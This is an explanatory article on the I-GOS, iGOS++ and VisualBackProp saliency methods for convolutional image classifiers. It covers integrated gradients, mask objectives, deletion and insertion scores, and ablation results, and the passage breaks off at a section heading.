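# I-GOS and VisualBackProp: two ways of showing which parts of an image a convolutional network used

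## What does a saliency map claim to show?

A saliency map is an image-sized map that scores each region of a picture by its influence on a neural network's output. People usually draw it as a coloured overlay, with red for high scores, and many papers call it a heatmap. An attribution method is any procedure that assigns a network's output to parts of its input. I-GOS and VisualBackProp are two such methods for convolutional neural networks, the standard networks for images in the 2010s. Qi, Khorram and Li at Oregon State University introduced I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimised Saliency) in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2020). Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and their academic co-authors built VisualBackProp to debug a network that steers a car (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, *VisualBackProp*, 2016).

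*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses a photograph of several sheep, one of them black, as an example. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, predicted that the photograph contained a cow. One way to investigate why is to remove a region of the picture and see what happens to the prediction "cow". I-GOS takes this approach, searching for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Another way is to look at where in the picture the network's layers were active, which VisualBackProp computes from the values inside the network. The paper's own method, also called RISE, takes the first approach by hiding random parts of an image thousands of times and averaging the results. It showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep.

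The two questions can have different answers, because layers may respond strongly to the white sheep even when that response contributes nothing to the score for "cow". The removal question also concerns one chosen output, so I-GOS can produce different maps for "cow" and "sheep", whereas VisualBackProp doesn't use a chosen class and produces the same map for both.

### From pixels to an output

A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter that matches a dark curved edge gives a large number wherever such an edge occurs. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. A rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), then replaces every negative number with zero. The next convolutional layer takes these feature maps as its input,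 and its filters respond to combinations of the patterns the earlier filters detected.

Feature maps usually get coarser with depth. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last feature maps in ResNet50 are 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide. Bojarski and colleagues started from the intuition that deep maps contain mostly relevant information at low resolution, while shallow maps are sharper but contain more irrelevant information.

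One or more fully connected layers follow the convolutional layers and turn the feature maps into an answer. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each. Its last fully connected layer had 1,000 outputs, one per class.

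Each of those outputs is a class score, an unbounded number S. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

An attribution method can use either a class's score before softmax or its probability after softmax, and the choice changes what the map means. For example, if there are only two classes, with a score of 1 for "cow" and 2 for "sheep", the probability of "cow" is 0.27. If covering a sheep in the image lowers the "sheep" score to 0 and leaves the "cow" score at 1, the probability of "cow" rises to 0.73, even though the evidence for a cow has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues used scores before softmax for this reason.

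Pre-softmax scores also have a weakness, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a network so that it adds to every score an amount that depends on one corner of its last pooling layer. The network's predictions and post-softmax heatmaps stay the same, but its pre-softmax heatmaps become badly distorted. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours using probabilities, except for methods whose gradients tend to vanish after softmax.

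This choice does not arise in regression, where a network predicts a number. The network in NVIDIA's car produced a single value, the angle of the steering wheel, with no softmax and no rival classes. What a map means is less obvious for such an output than for the class "cow".

### The gradient, and where it goes flat

The oldest way to estimate a pixel's influence on a network like these is the gradient: the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. If a score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the weights themselves would say how much each pixel mattered. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

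$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + \nabla S_c(I_0) \cdot (I - I_0)$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion whose weights are the gradient ∇S_c(I₀). Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient with one backward pass through the network, took its largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a saliency map.

The approximation holds for tiny changes. Removing a sheep is a large change, and Qi and colleagues make this their main complaint about gradient maps. The trouble is worst where the output has saturated, meaning that it has already risen as far as it will go and responds no further. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU:

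$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a function has one input, x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient map would give x no influence, even though x raised the output from 0 to 1.

Real networks behave this way too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test in which researchers scaled the brightness of whole images from zero to its true level and ran them through Inception, an image classifier from Google. The output changed mostly at low brightness and then flattened. The intermediate layers flattened too, so softmax's upper limit of 1 cannot be the whole explanation.

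### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to average the gradient over a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, an input for which the prediction is near zero, to the actual input x. The integrated gradient for pixel i is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where F is the network's output and α says how far along the line one has gone. In the one-input example, take x′ = 0 and x = 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which makes the average ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, exactly the amount by which the output rose.

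The attributions of all the pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues say this is especially desirable when people use the model's output as a number, for example to set insurance premiums. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change in F to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik rule from economics, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

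The baseline matters just as much. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image for object recognition, but the formula multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a pure black pixel. The darkest parts of a black sheep would therefore get almost no attribution, however heavily the network relied on them. With a grey baseline, Qi and colleagues found that very light and very dark pixels scored high whether or not they mattered, and the maps were diffuse. I-GOS uses the averaged gradient as a search direction instead.

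### Masks, baselines and two scores

To remove part of an image, one has to put something in its place. I-GOS does this with a mask M, a grid of values from 0 to 1 that says how much of each pixel to keep, and a baseline image Ĩ that fills in the rest:

$$\Phi(I, M) = I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1 - M)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a pixel with brightness 200 in the photograph and 120 in the baseline image, a mask value of 0.25 gives a brightness of 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140.

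The baseline image should hold little evidence for the prediction, and it is usually a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. A flat grey fill creates sharp borders that the network responds to. Petsiuk and colleagues mention an oval patch revealed on a plain canvas, which a classifier may well classify as a balloon. The blur has to be strong enough to remove the evidence. Qi and colleagues found that the blur in the RISE experiments did not always bring the network's confidence to zero, and used a heavier one.

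The same operation can also grade a finished map, and Petsiuk and colleagues used it to define two scores that most later work has adopted. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels in order of their rank in the map, highest first, and plots the predicted probability at each step. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better. For example, the probability might be 1 for the intact image and then 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 as successive quarters of the image are removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips, each a quarter wide, with average heights of 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The area is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.25. A poorer ranking of the same pixels might give 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for an area of 0.675.

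The insertion score is the area under the rising curve as pixels are restored to the baseline image, highest-ranked first, so higher is better. The deletion and insertion scores can disagree sharply, because removing scattered pixels can break a prediction even when restoring them is not enough to produce it. On 5,000 photographs with the classifier VGG19, Qi and colleagues measured deletion scores of 0.066 for integrated gradients and 0.108 for RISE, which favour integrated gradients. The insertion scores were 0.255 and 0.514, which strongly favour RISE.

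Neither number means much without a comparison. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, a method that weights the last feature maps by their gradients, with a random ordering of pixels. Over 200 test images, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.081, against 0.211 for random order. Its insertion score was 0.888, against 0.605. Grad-CAM clearly beat random order on both measures, but random order alone achieved a good part of each result.

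### Looking right and being right

These scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map matches what actually determines the network's output. Under the strict definition in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Plausibility is how well a map matches what a person expects the network to use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, because an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

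The Oregon State group encountered that case in its own work. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the group's retrospective, describes its early reliance on a method called Excitation Backprop. The method did well on the pointing game, a test that counts a hit when a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. Other researchers then showed that maps of this type tend to follow strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. Objects usually have the strongest edges in a photograph, so the maps still highlighted the objects. A map that follows edges would outline the black sheep well but give no evidence about why the network predicted a cow.

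A faithful map can also look wrong. If a network recognises cars partly by the road underneath them, a correct map will mark the road, and the pointing game will count this as an error. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photo of a dog beside a book, which a network classified as a greyhound with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Either the map is wrong or the network did use the book, and there is no correct answer to check against. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between a faulty method, a faulty network and the side effects of altering the image, so they argued from axioms instead.

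### Where the two methods belong

Surveys commonly sort attribution methods by what they compute from: gradients, changes to the input, or activations inside the network. Simonyan's map and integrated gradients are gradient methods, RISE is a perturbation method, and Grad-CAM is an activation method that uses gradients as weights. I-GOS is a perturbation method that uses gradients to find its mask. VisualBackProp is an activation method and, despite its name, carries values rather than gradients back through the network. These methods date from 2013 to 2020, and the field has since moved to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, one of them convolutional, but did not include I-GOS or VisualBackProp. When the methods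 were ranked by the pointing game on each network, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical order. Good results on convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence of how a method would do on the networks now in common use.

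## How does I-GOS find the regions a prediction depends on?

I-GOS adapts an older method, which Qi and colleagues call Mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced that method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* as a "deletion game", where the goal is to find the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the network's score for a chosen class drop sharply. They framed this as a minimisation problem and solved it by gradient descent. I-GOS addresses the same problem but replaces the gradient used in the search.

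### The mask objective

Fong and Vedaldi look for the mask M that minimises the function below, where Φ(I, M) is again the blend of the image I and the baseline image:

$$F(M) = f_c\big(\Phi(I, M)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M), \qquad 0 \le M \le 1$$

The first term is the network's score for class c on the masked image. Fong and Vedaldi used the softmax probability as this score. On its own, this term would favour replacing the whole image with the baseline, which contains almost no evidence for the class.

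The second term prevents that by penalizing the area removed. It sums 1 − M over all pixels, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.25 contributes 0.75, and multiplies the sum by the weight λ₁. Removing a region therefore lowers the objective only if it reduces the score by more than it adds to the penalty.

TV stands for total variation, which measures how much the mask changes from each pixel to its neighbours:

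$$\mathrm{TV}(M) = \sum_u \lVert \nabla M(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta$$

The total variation penalty favours compact regions with soft borders. Suppose a mask removes four pixels from a strip of eight. If the four form a block in the middle, the mask value jumps twice, once at each end of the block. If they alternate with pixels that stay, it jumps seven times. Both masks have the same area penalty, but the scattered one has three and a half times the total variation penalty. With the exponent β = 3, the value Fong and Vedaldi used, a single drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the penalty, whereas two drops of 0.5 add only 0.125 each.

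Someone has to choose λ₁ and λ₂, which affect how large the highlighted region is. Qi and colleagues fixed one pair of values for each mask resolution. A more recent method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the smallest region that preserves an output, and its optimisation adjusts the average size of the mask along with the mask itself.

This formulation is attractive partly because anyone can check the result by editing the picture. For a photograph of chocolate sauce, Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon on the plate but not the jar of sauce. They then blurred each object by hand, and blurring the spoon did lower the score more than blurring the jar. The training photographs for "chocolate sauce" seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

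### Slow progress and local optima

Gradient descent computes how F changes with each mask value, moves the mask slightly in the direction that lowers F, and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 iterations per image using Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each variable. Qi and colleagues allowed up to 500 when they tested the method.

The more serious fault is that the search can end at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves even though a very different mask would be much better. This happens because the score of a deep network isn't convex. The two penalties are convex, so going downhill on them alone would always lead to their lowest point. Suppose a network can recognise an impala equally well from its head or from its legs. Covering part of the head adds to the area penalty and leaves the score unchanged, because the legs are enough. Covering both the head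 and the legs would destroy the prediction, but every small change towards that mask makes F worse.

Qi and colleagues show that Mask highlighted the grass in a photograph of an impala and a person in a photograph of a yawl, a sailing boat. They attribute both results to local optima. However, networks do sometimes rely on the background, so a mask on the grass is weak evidence that the search failed. The final value of F is a better guide, because a lower value on the same problem means a better solution, whatever the map looks like.

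### Averaging gradients on the way to the baseline

Unlike in most problems of this kind, we know in advance roughly where part of the objective is lowest. An all-zero mask turns the picture into the baseline image, which is chosen to have a score near the minimum. This mask is also perfectly smooth, so only the area penalty rules it out.

Qi and colleagues treat the penalties as limits on how much area a mask may remove and how much the mask may vary. The all-zero mask falls outside these limits, but they speculate that searching towards it, restrained by the penalties, would find a better mask than following the local slope.

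Heading straight for the all-zero mask would explain nothing, because it would fade every pixel at the same rate. The search needs a direction that tells pixels apart, and I-GOS gets one from integrated gradients. It scales the mask towards zero in S equal stages, computes the gradient of the score at each stage, and averages:

$$\nabla^{IG} f_c(M) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{S}\,\nabla_{M}\, f_c\big(\Phi(I, \tfrac{s}{S} M)\big)$$

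Here ∇_M is the gradient with respect to the mask, and S is usually 20. The last term, where s = S, comes from the ordinary gradient. The others come from images closer to the baseline, where the evidence for the class is weaker and the score may respond to changes that don't affect it on the full image.

Differentiating with respect to M adds two factors to each term. The first is s/S, because a change in M changes the scaled mask by only s/S as much. As a result, the points nearest the baseline count least. The second is the difference between the image and the baseline at that pixel. This factor is a nuisance in plain integrated gradients but appropriate when searching for a mask, because replacing a pixel with an identical blurred copy changes nothing.

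The penalties keep their ordinary gradients. I-GOS adds them to the integrated one to obtain what Qi and colleagues call the total gradient:

$$TG(M) = \nabla^{IG} f_c(M) + \nabla\big(\lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)\big)$$

The integrated part points towards masks that lower the score, while the other part pushes back against area and roughness.

### An example with three pixels

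Suppose an image has three pixels with mask values m₁, m₂ and m₃, and the score is min(1, m₁ + m₂). Either of the first two pixels is enough for a full score, and the third has no effect on it. The area penalty is 0.05 per pixel, and there is no total variation term, for simplicity. The search starts from the mask (1, 1, 1), where the score is 1, the penalty is 0 and F = 1.

The ordinary gradient of the score is zero for all three pixels. The sum m₁ + m₂ is 2, far above the point where the score saturates, so small changes to the mask don't affect the score. The area penalty has a kink at a mask value of 1, so it has no single slope there. Any slope that fits at the kink is called a subgradient, and 0 is a valid choice. With that choice, plain gradient descent would never change the mask.

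Now take five points on the path to the all-zero mask:

| Scale s/S | Scaled m₁ + m₂ | Score | Gradient for m₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |

The average for m₁ is (0.2 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.12. The average for m₂ is the same, and the average for m₃ is 0. The integrated gradient is therefore (0.12, 0.12, 0), which correctly picks out the two pixels that matter.

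The search subtracts a multiple of this, set by the step size, from the mask. A step of 5 gives the mask (0.4, 0.4, 1). The score falls to 0.8, the penalty rises to 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06, and F drops from 1 to 0.86. A step of 2 gives (0.76, 0.76, 1). The first two values still add up to more than 1, so the score stays at 1 while the penalty rises to 0.024, and F rises to 1.024. Every step shorter than about 4.4 makes F worse, which is why I-GOS tries large steps first.

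In the next iteration, which starts from (0.4, 0.4, 1), the score no longer saturates at any point on the path, so the integrated gradient for each of the first two pixels rises to 0.6. Subtracting the area penalty of 0.05 leaves 0.55. A step of 1 would take both values below zero, and clipping them at zero gives the mask (0, 0, 1) with F = 0.1. This is the lowest F any mask can reach. Removing the third pixel too would raise it to 0.15.

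Fong and Vedaldi avoided the flat spot in this example by starting with the smallest disc in the centre of the picture that suppressed 99% of the score, rather than with an intact image. This does not help with flat regions that the search reaches later.

### Choosing the step size

An integrated gradient takes about 20 times as much work as an ordinary one, so Qi and colleagues wanted to get as much as possible out of each. They used a backtracking line search, which tries a long step and shortens it until the objective falls by enough. The standard test for "enough", the Armijo condition, compares the fall with the slope of the objective in the direction of movement. That test presupposes a downhill slope, which an integrated gradient can't guarantee. In the three-pixel example the slope of the score was zero at the start. Qi and colleagues replaced the true gradient in the condition with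 the total gradient and accept a step of size α if

$$F\big(M - \alpha\,TG(M)\big) - F(M) \le -\alpha\,\beta\;TG(M)^{T}\,TG(M)$$

This β is a different constant from the exponent in the total variation, and Qi and colleagues set it to 0.0001. In the example, a step of 5 has to lower F by at least 5 × 0.0001 × 0.0288, or about 0.000014, and it lowers F by 0.14. In practice, the condition accepts almost any step that lowers F.

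The search starts with α at an upper limit and multiplies it by a fixed factor below 1 each time the step fails the condition. If α reaches a lower limit, I-GOS takes that smallest step even if it fails the condition, so a single iteration can raise F.

The line search itself takes a lot of computation. In later work from the same group, *Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2023) replaced the line search in iGOS++, the successor to I-GOS, with Nesterov's accelerated gradient, which carries part of each step over into the next. For an object detector and a 25 by 25 mask, the time per image fell from 138 to 62 seconds and the scores improved slightly. Adam was just as fast but gave worse scores and left scattered specks in the maps. These runs had at most five iterations, so they mainly compare early progress.

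### Noise and coarse masks

Changing an image to lower a class score is also how people construct adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a network fail. The mask objective can therefore produce an adversarial mask, which destroys the prediction by exploiting a weakness of the network instead of covering the evidence the network used. Fong and Vedaldi encountered such masks early on. In one photograph, the search left a pole in place and produced sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup.

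Part of the trouble is that a network behaves predictably only on pictures that resemble its training data, as *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* points out. A mask of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 free values, which give it many ways to produce pictures unlike that data.

I-GOS shares the blurred baseline and the total variation penalty with Mask, and adds two precautions. It adds fresh random noise to the image at each of the 20 points on the path, so a mask that depends on one picture's exact pixel values has little advantage. It can also optimise a coarser mask and enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells, before applying it. A mask of 28 by 28 cells has only 784 values, each governing a patch about 8 pixels wide, so it can't contain fine patterns. Qi and colleagues found 28 by 28 maps more pleasing to look at,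 but these maps show less detail, and thin objects sometimes needed full resolution.

The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set every value of the mask to 1, which leaves the image intact.
2. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image and scale it by 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1. Use each scaled mask to blend a freshly noised copy of the image with the baseline.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards on all 20 pictures and average the gradients of the class score with respect to the mask.
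4. Add the gradients of the area and total variation penalties.
5. Find a step size by trying a large step and shortening it.
6. Subtract that multiple of the total gradient from the mask and clip the values to between 0 and 1.
7. Return to step 2 until the mask settles or the iterations run out. Qi and colleagues allowed 15 in their timing tests.

The saliency map is the finished mask turned upside down, 1 − M, so that the regions the search removed get the highest scores.

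### Why should this direction be better?

Qi and colleagues could not prove that I-GOS converges. They report that it never diverged in their experiments, though it sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

What they did prove concerns quadratic functions, the simplest kind of bowl. Let x be the current point and x₀ the baseline. The average gradient over S points on the line between them is

$$\nabla^{IG} f(x) = \frac{S+1}{2S}\,\nabla f(x) + \frac{S-1}{2S}\,\nabla f(x_0)$$

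If the baseline is the lowest point of the bowl, the gradient there is zero, so the second part disappears. With S = 20, the integrated gradient is 0.525 times the ordinary one and points in the same direction. The proof omits the factor s/S that comes from differentiating with respect to the mask. Including it changes the multiple to about 0.36 but does not change the direction.

This means that averaging does no harm where gradient descent already works, but it gives no reason to expect a gain. Any advantage has to come from the ways a network's score differs from a quadratic bowl, such as the saturation in the three-pixel example, and the proposition doesn't cover those.

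A better justification came later. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020), in *iGOS++*, observed that the total gradient is the ordinary gradient of a different objective:

$$\min_M\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_c\big(\Phi(I, \tfrac{s}{S} M)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

This objective replaces the score under one mask with the average score under S versions of it, ranging from very strong removal to the unchanged mask. I-GOS can then be seen as gradient descent on a smoother problem. In the three-pixel example, the average score for the intact mask is (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.84. The step of 2, which raised the original objective to 1.024, lowers the averaged one from 0.84 to 0.789. The averaged objective no longer has the flat spot, so even short steps lower it.

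Under the new reading, I-GOS is also inconsistent because it takes each step's direction from the averaged objective but its line search tests the step on the original objective. The line search can therefore reject a step that improves the averaged objective. In iGOS++, Khorram and colleagues changed the test to measure the decrease in the objective over all the points on the path.

The two objectives can also have different best answers. If the area penalty in the example rises to 0.45 per pixel, removing the first two pixels scores 0.9 on both objectives. The intact image scores 1 on the original objective, which is worse, but 0.84 on the averaged one, which is better. A method that minimises the average is therefore solving a related but different problem, and only experiments can show whether its solutions also do well on the original objective.

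Averaging does not remove the local optima altogether. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, extended iGOS++ to models that answer questions about pictures in free text, and still found it difficult to get the optimisation to converge. They added a further convex penalty that makes the problem easier at the start and fades over the iterations.

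### Losses, ablations and run times

The most direct way to compare I-GOS with Mask is to have both minimise the same F. Qi and colleagues did this on the classifier VGG19, using 28 by 28 masks and three settings of the penalties. With the lightest penalties (λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0.2), I-GOS reached an average F of 0.224 and Mask reached 0.335. The values were 0.374 and 0.486 with penalties ten times as heavy, and 0.610 and 0.679 with penalties a hundred times as heavy. I-GOS found the better solution each time, but the gap narrowed as the penalties grew, from an F a third lower than Mask's to one a tenth lower. I-GOS also had better deletion and insertion scores in all three settings.

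These results support the claim that I-GOS escapes some of the optima that trap Mask. They show less clearly why, because the two methods differ in their starting points, use of noise and choice of steps as well as in their gradients. Qi and colleagues ran an ablation, removing three components of I-GOS in turn to see what each contributed. None of the three variants replaced the integrated gradient with the ordinary one and kept the rest, which would have been the cleanest test of the central idea. Adam performed poorly in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the choice of optimiser may account for part of the gap between I-GOS and Mask.

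The table gives the ablation results on VGG19. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

| Score and mask size | Full I-GOS | No total variation | No noise | Fixed step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 224 × 224 | 0.0336 | 0.0308 | 0.0559 | 0.0393 |
| Insertion, 224 × 224 | 0.5246 | 0.3712 | 0.4194 | 0.5024 |
| Deletion, 28 × 28 | 0.0899 | 0.0841 | 0.0872 | 0.0906 |
| Insertion, 28 × 28 | 0.5701 | 0.5181 | 0.5634 | 0.5403 |

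Removing the total variation penalty, which encourages smooth masks, slightly improves the deletion score at full resolution but lowers the insertion score from 0.5246 to 0.3712. This is what one would expect of adversarial masks, which break the prediction efficiently but select pixels that are not enough to restore it. The penalty would therefore look harmful if judged by the deletion score alone.

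Adding noise matters a lot at full resolution but hardly at all at 28 by 28, where the coarse mask already rules out fine patterns. In Qi and colleagues' example of a daddy longlegs, the map covers the whole length of the legs with noise but is more adversarial without it. They suggest that breaking each leg at some point may be enough to lower the network's confidence. The line search has the smallest effect of the three at full resolution, although replacing it with a fixed step worsens every measure.

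Qi and colleagues also timed the methods on 5,000 photographs with ResNet50 and one graphics card. At full resolution, I-GOS took 6.07 seconds per image, Mask took 17.03, and RISE took 61.77. I-GOS needed 13 iterations on average, while Mask could run up to 500. I-GOS is only about three times as fast as Mask because each of its iterations involves 20 gradients and several trial steps. Plain integrated gradients and Grad-CAM take less than a second.

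Khorram and colleagues later rewrote the I-GOS code, which cut its running time to about 1.5 seconds. They compare this with the old times for Mask and RISE, so the new gap is partly due to better programming.

### Where the search fails

Qi and colleagues show one image for which I-GOS produced an adversarial mask. When they restored the highest-ranked pixels to the baseline, the prediction did not recover until they had restored almost the whole image. They say optimisation methods usually work badly when the network's confidence in the class is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. Khorram and colleagues report the same weakness in iGOS++.

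I-GOS has trouble with low-confidence predictions because of its objective. If the score is a probability of 0.01, removing evidence can lower F by at most 0.01, and the penalties on a mask of any useful size may be larger than that. XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a page in a toolkit for explainable AI, connects the weakness to the path between the image and the baseline. When the score is close to zero at both ends, the gradients in between add up to only a small change. RISE does not seem to have the same problem. It did better than I-GOS on the pointing game, where Qi and colleagues noticed that many of the labels had very low scores.

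It is less clear why a confident but wrong prediction should be hard to explain. This limitation is more awkward for users, who most want an explanation when a network has made a mistake. The photograph of sheep that ResNet50 classified as a cow is an example, so an I-GOS map for "cow" may not be reliable.

The insertion curve gives some warning of a bad map, because computing it takes only the image, the map and the network. If the curve stays flat until nearly all the pixels are back, the map has probably missed the evidence. But the curve can also stay flat because the evidence is spread across the image. Qi and colleagues ran I-GOS on photographs they had altered slightly all over to make VGG19 predict a false class. Almost the whole image had to return before the network predicted that class, because the evidence was spread so widely that no small region could have restored the prediction.

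## Why did I-GOS need a second version, and what does iGOS++ do differently?

I-GOS can also fail on an image that the network classifies easily. Khorram and colleagues show this with a photograph of a tiger beetle, an insect with long, thin legs. At full resolution, the I-GOS mask covered scattered points, many on the legs. Removing these points broke the legs into pieces and destroyed the prediction. But when the researchers showed the network only the highest-ranked 6% of the pixels, its confidence in "tiger beetle" was very low. The top 6% of the iGOS++ map, which covers the legs in full, gave a confidence of 99.2%.

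The I-GOS mask for the beetle is adversarial, because it marks points where the prediction breaks easily and leaves out most of the evidence for that prediction. Finer masks make the problem worse. On ResNet50, the insertion score of I-GOS fell from 0.663 with a 7 by 7 mask to 0.585 with a 224 by 224 mask.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Evidence is necessary if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if the prediction survives with nothing else. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, put a number on each. For a set of regions S in an image made up of regions U,

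$$\mathrm{Suff}(S) = f(x_S), \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(S) = 1 - f(x_{U \setminus S})$$

Here f is the probability of the output, x_S is the image with only S visible, and the other image shows everything except S.

Suppose an image has two pixels that matter. If the network needs both, like two halves of a beetle's leg, then one pixel alone has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. If either is enough, like the head and the legs of the impala in the earlier example, then one pixel alone has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A search for the smallest necessary set finds one pixel in the first case and both in the second, while a search for the smallest sufficient set finds both in the first and one in the second. A search finds both pixels in each case only if it requires the set to be necessary and sufficient.

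The pattern in the impala example can also occur in photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a picture of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing that patch left the confidence high.

### Two masks and their product

iGOS++ demands both properties. The simplest way to do this would be to subtract an insertion term, the score with only the highlighted region visible, from the I-GOS objective. Khorram and colleagues tried this and got better results by optimising two masks, a deletion mask M_x and an insertion mask M_y, whose pixel-by-pixel product is the final answer:

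$$\begin{aligned}\min_{M_x,\,M_y}\; & f_c\big(\Phi(I, M_x)\big) - f_c\big(\Phi(I, 1 - M_y)\big) \\ & + f_c\big(\Phi(I, M_{xy})\big) - f_c\big(\Phi(I, 1 - M_{xy})\big) \\ & + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M_{xy} \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{BTV}(M_{xy}), \qquad M_{xy} = M_x \odot M_y\end{aligned}$$

The top line of the objective has a separate term for each mask. The deletion mask has to lower the class score, as in I-GOS. The insertion mask is inverted, as 1 − M_y, so the network receives only the region that the mask would remove. This term has a minus sign, so minimising the objective raises the class score for that region.

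The middle line applies the same two requirements to the product, so removing the final mask's region has to destroy the prediction, and showing only that region has to restore it. The bottom line contains the penalties on area and roughness, which apply only to the product. BTV is a new version of total variation.

A mask value of 0 means the pixel is removed, so the product of the two masks is 0 wherever either mask is 0. The finished map, 1 − M_xy, therefore highlights everything that either mask highlights, not just the area where they overlap. The area penalty encourages overlap, because a pixel removed by both masks adds no more to the penalty than a pixel removed by only one.

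Khorram and colleagues argue that an adversarial mask is unlikely to meet both demands. Removing parts of the beetle's legs lowers the score, but showing only those parts does not raise it.

### An integrated gradient for insertion

The search starts with all mask values at 1, which is a bad starting point for the insertion term because the picture is then the blurred baseline with nothing restored. Suppose the score is r₁ × r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the visible fractions of two pixels. Both start at 0, and revealing a little of just one pixel leaves the product at 0, so the ordinary gradient is zero.

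I-GOS escapes flat regions by averaging gradients on the way to the baseline image. For insertion, iGOS++ averages them on the way to the original image:

$$\nabla^{IG} h_c(M) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla_M\, f_c\big(\Phi(I,\, 1 - \tfrac{s}{S} M)\big)$$

With five points on the path, the visible share of each pixel in the example is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The gradients for the first mask value are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.16. Gradient descent therefore lowers both mask values, which starts to reveal both pixels.

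Deletion and insertion use different pictures, but both paths scale the mask towards zero. For insertion, an all-zero mask gives the full photograph, which usually has a high score. So, apart from the penalties, the deletion and insertion objectives push the mask in the same direction.

### Smoothness that follows the image

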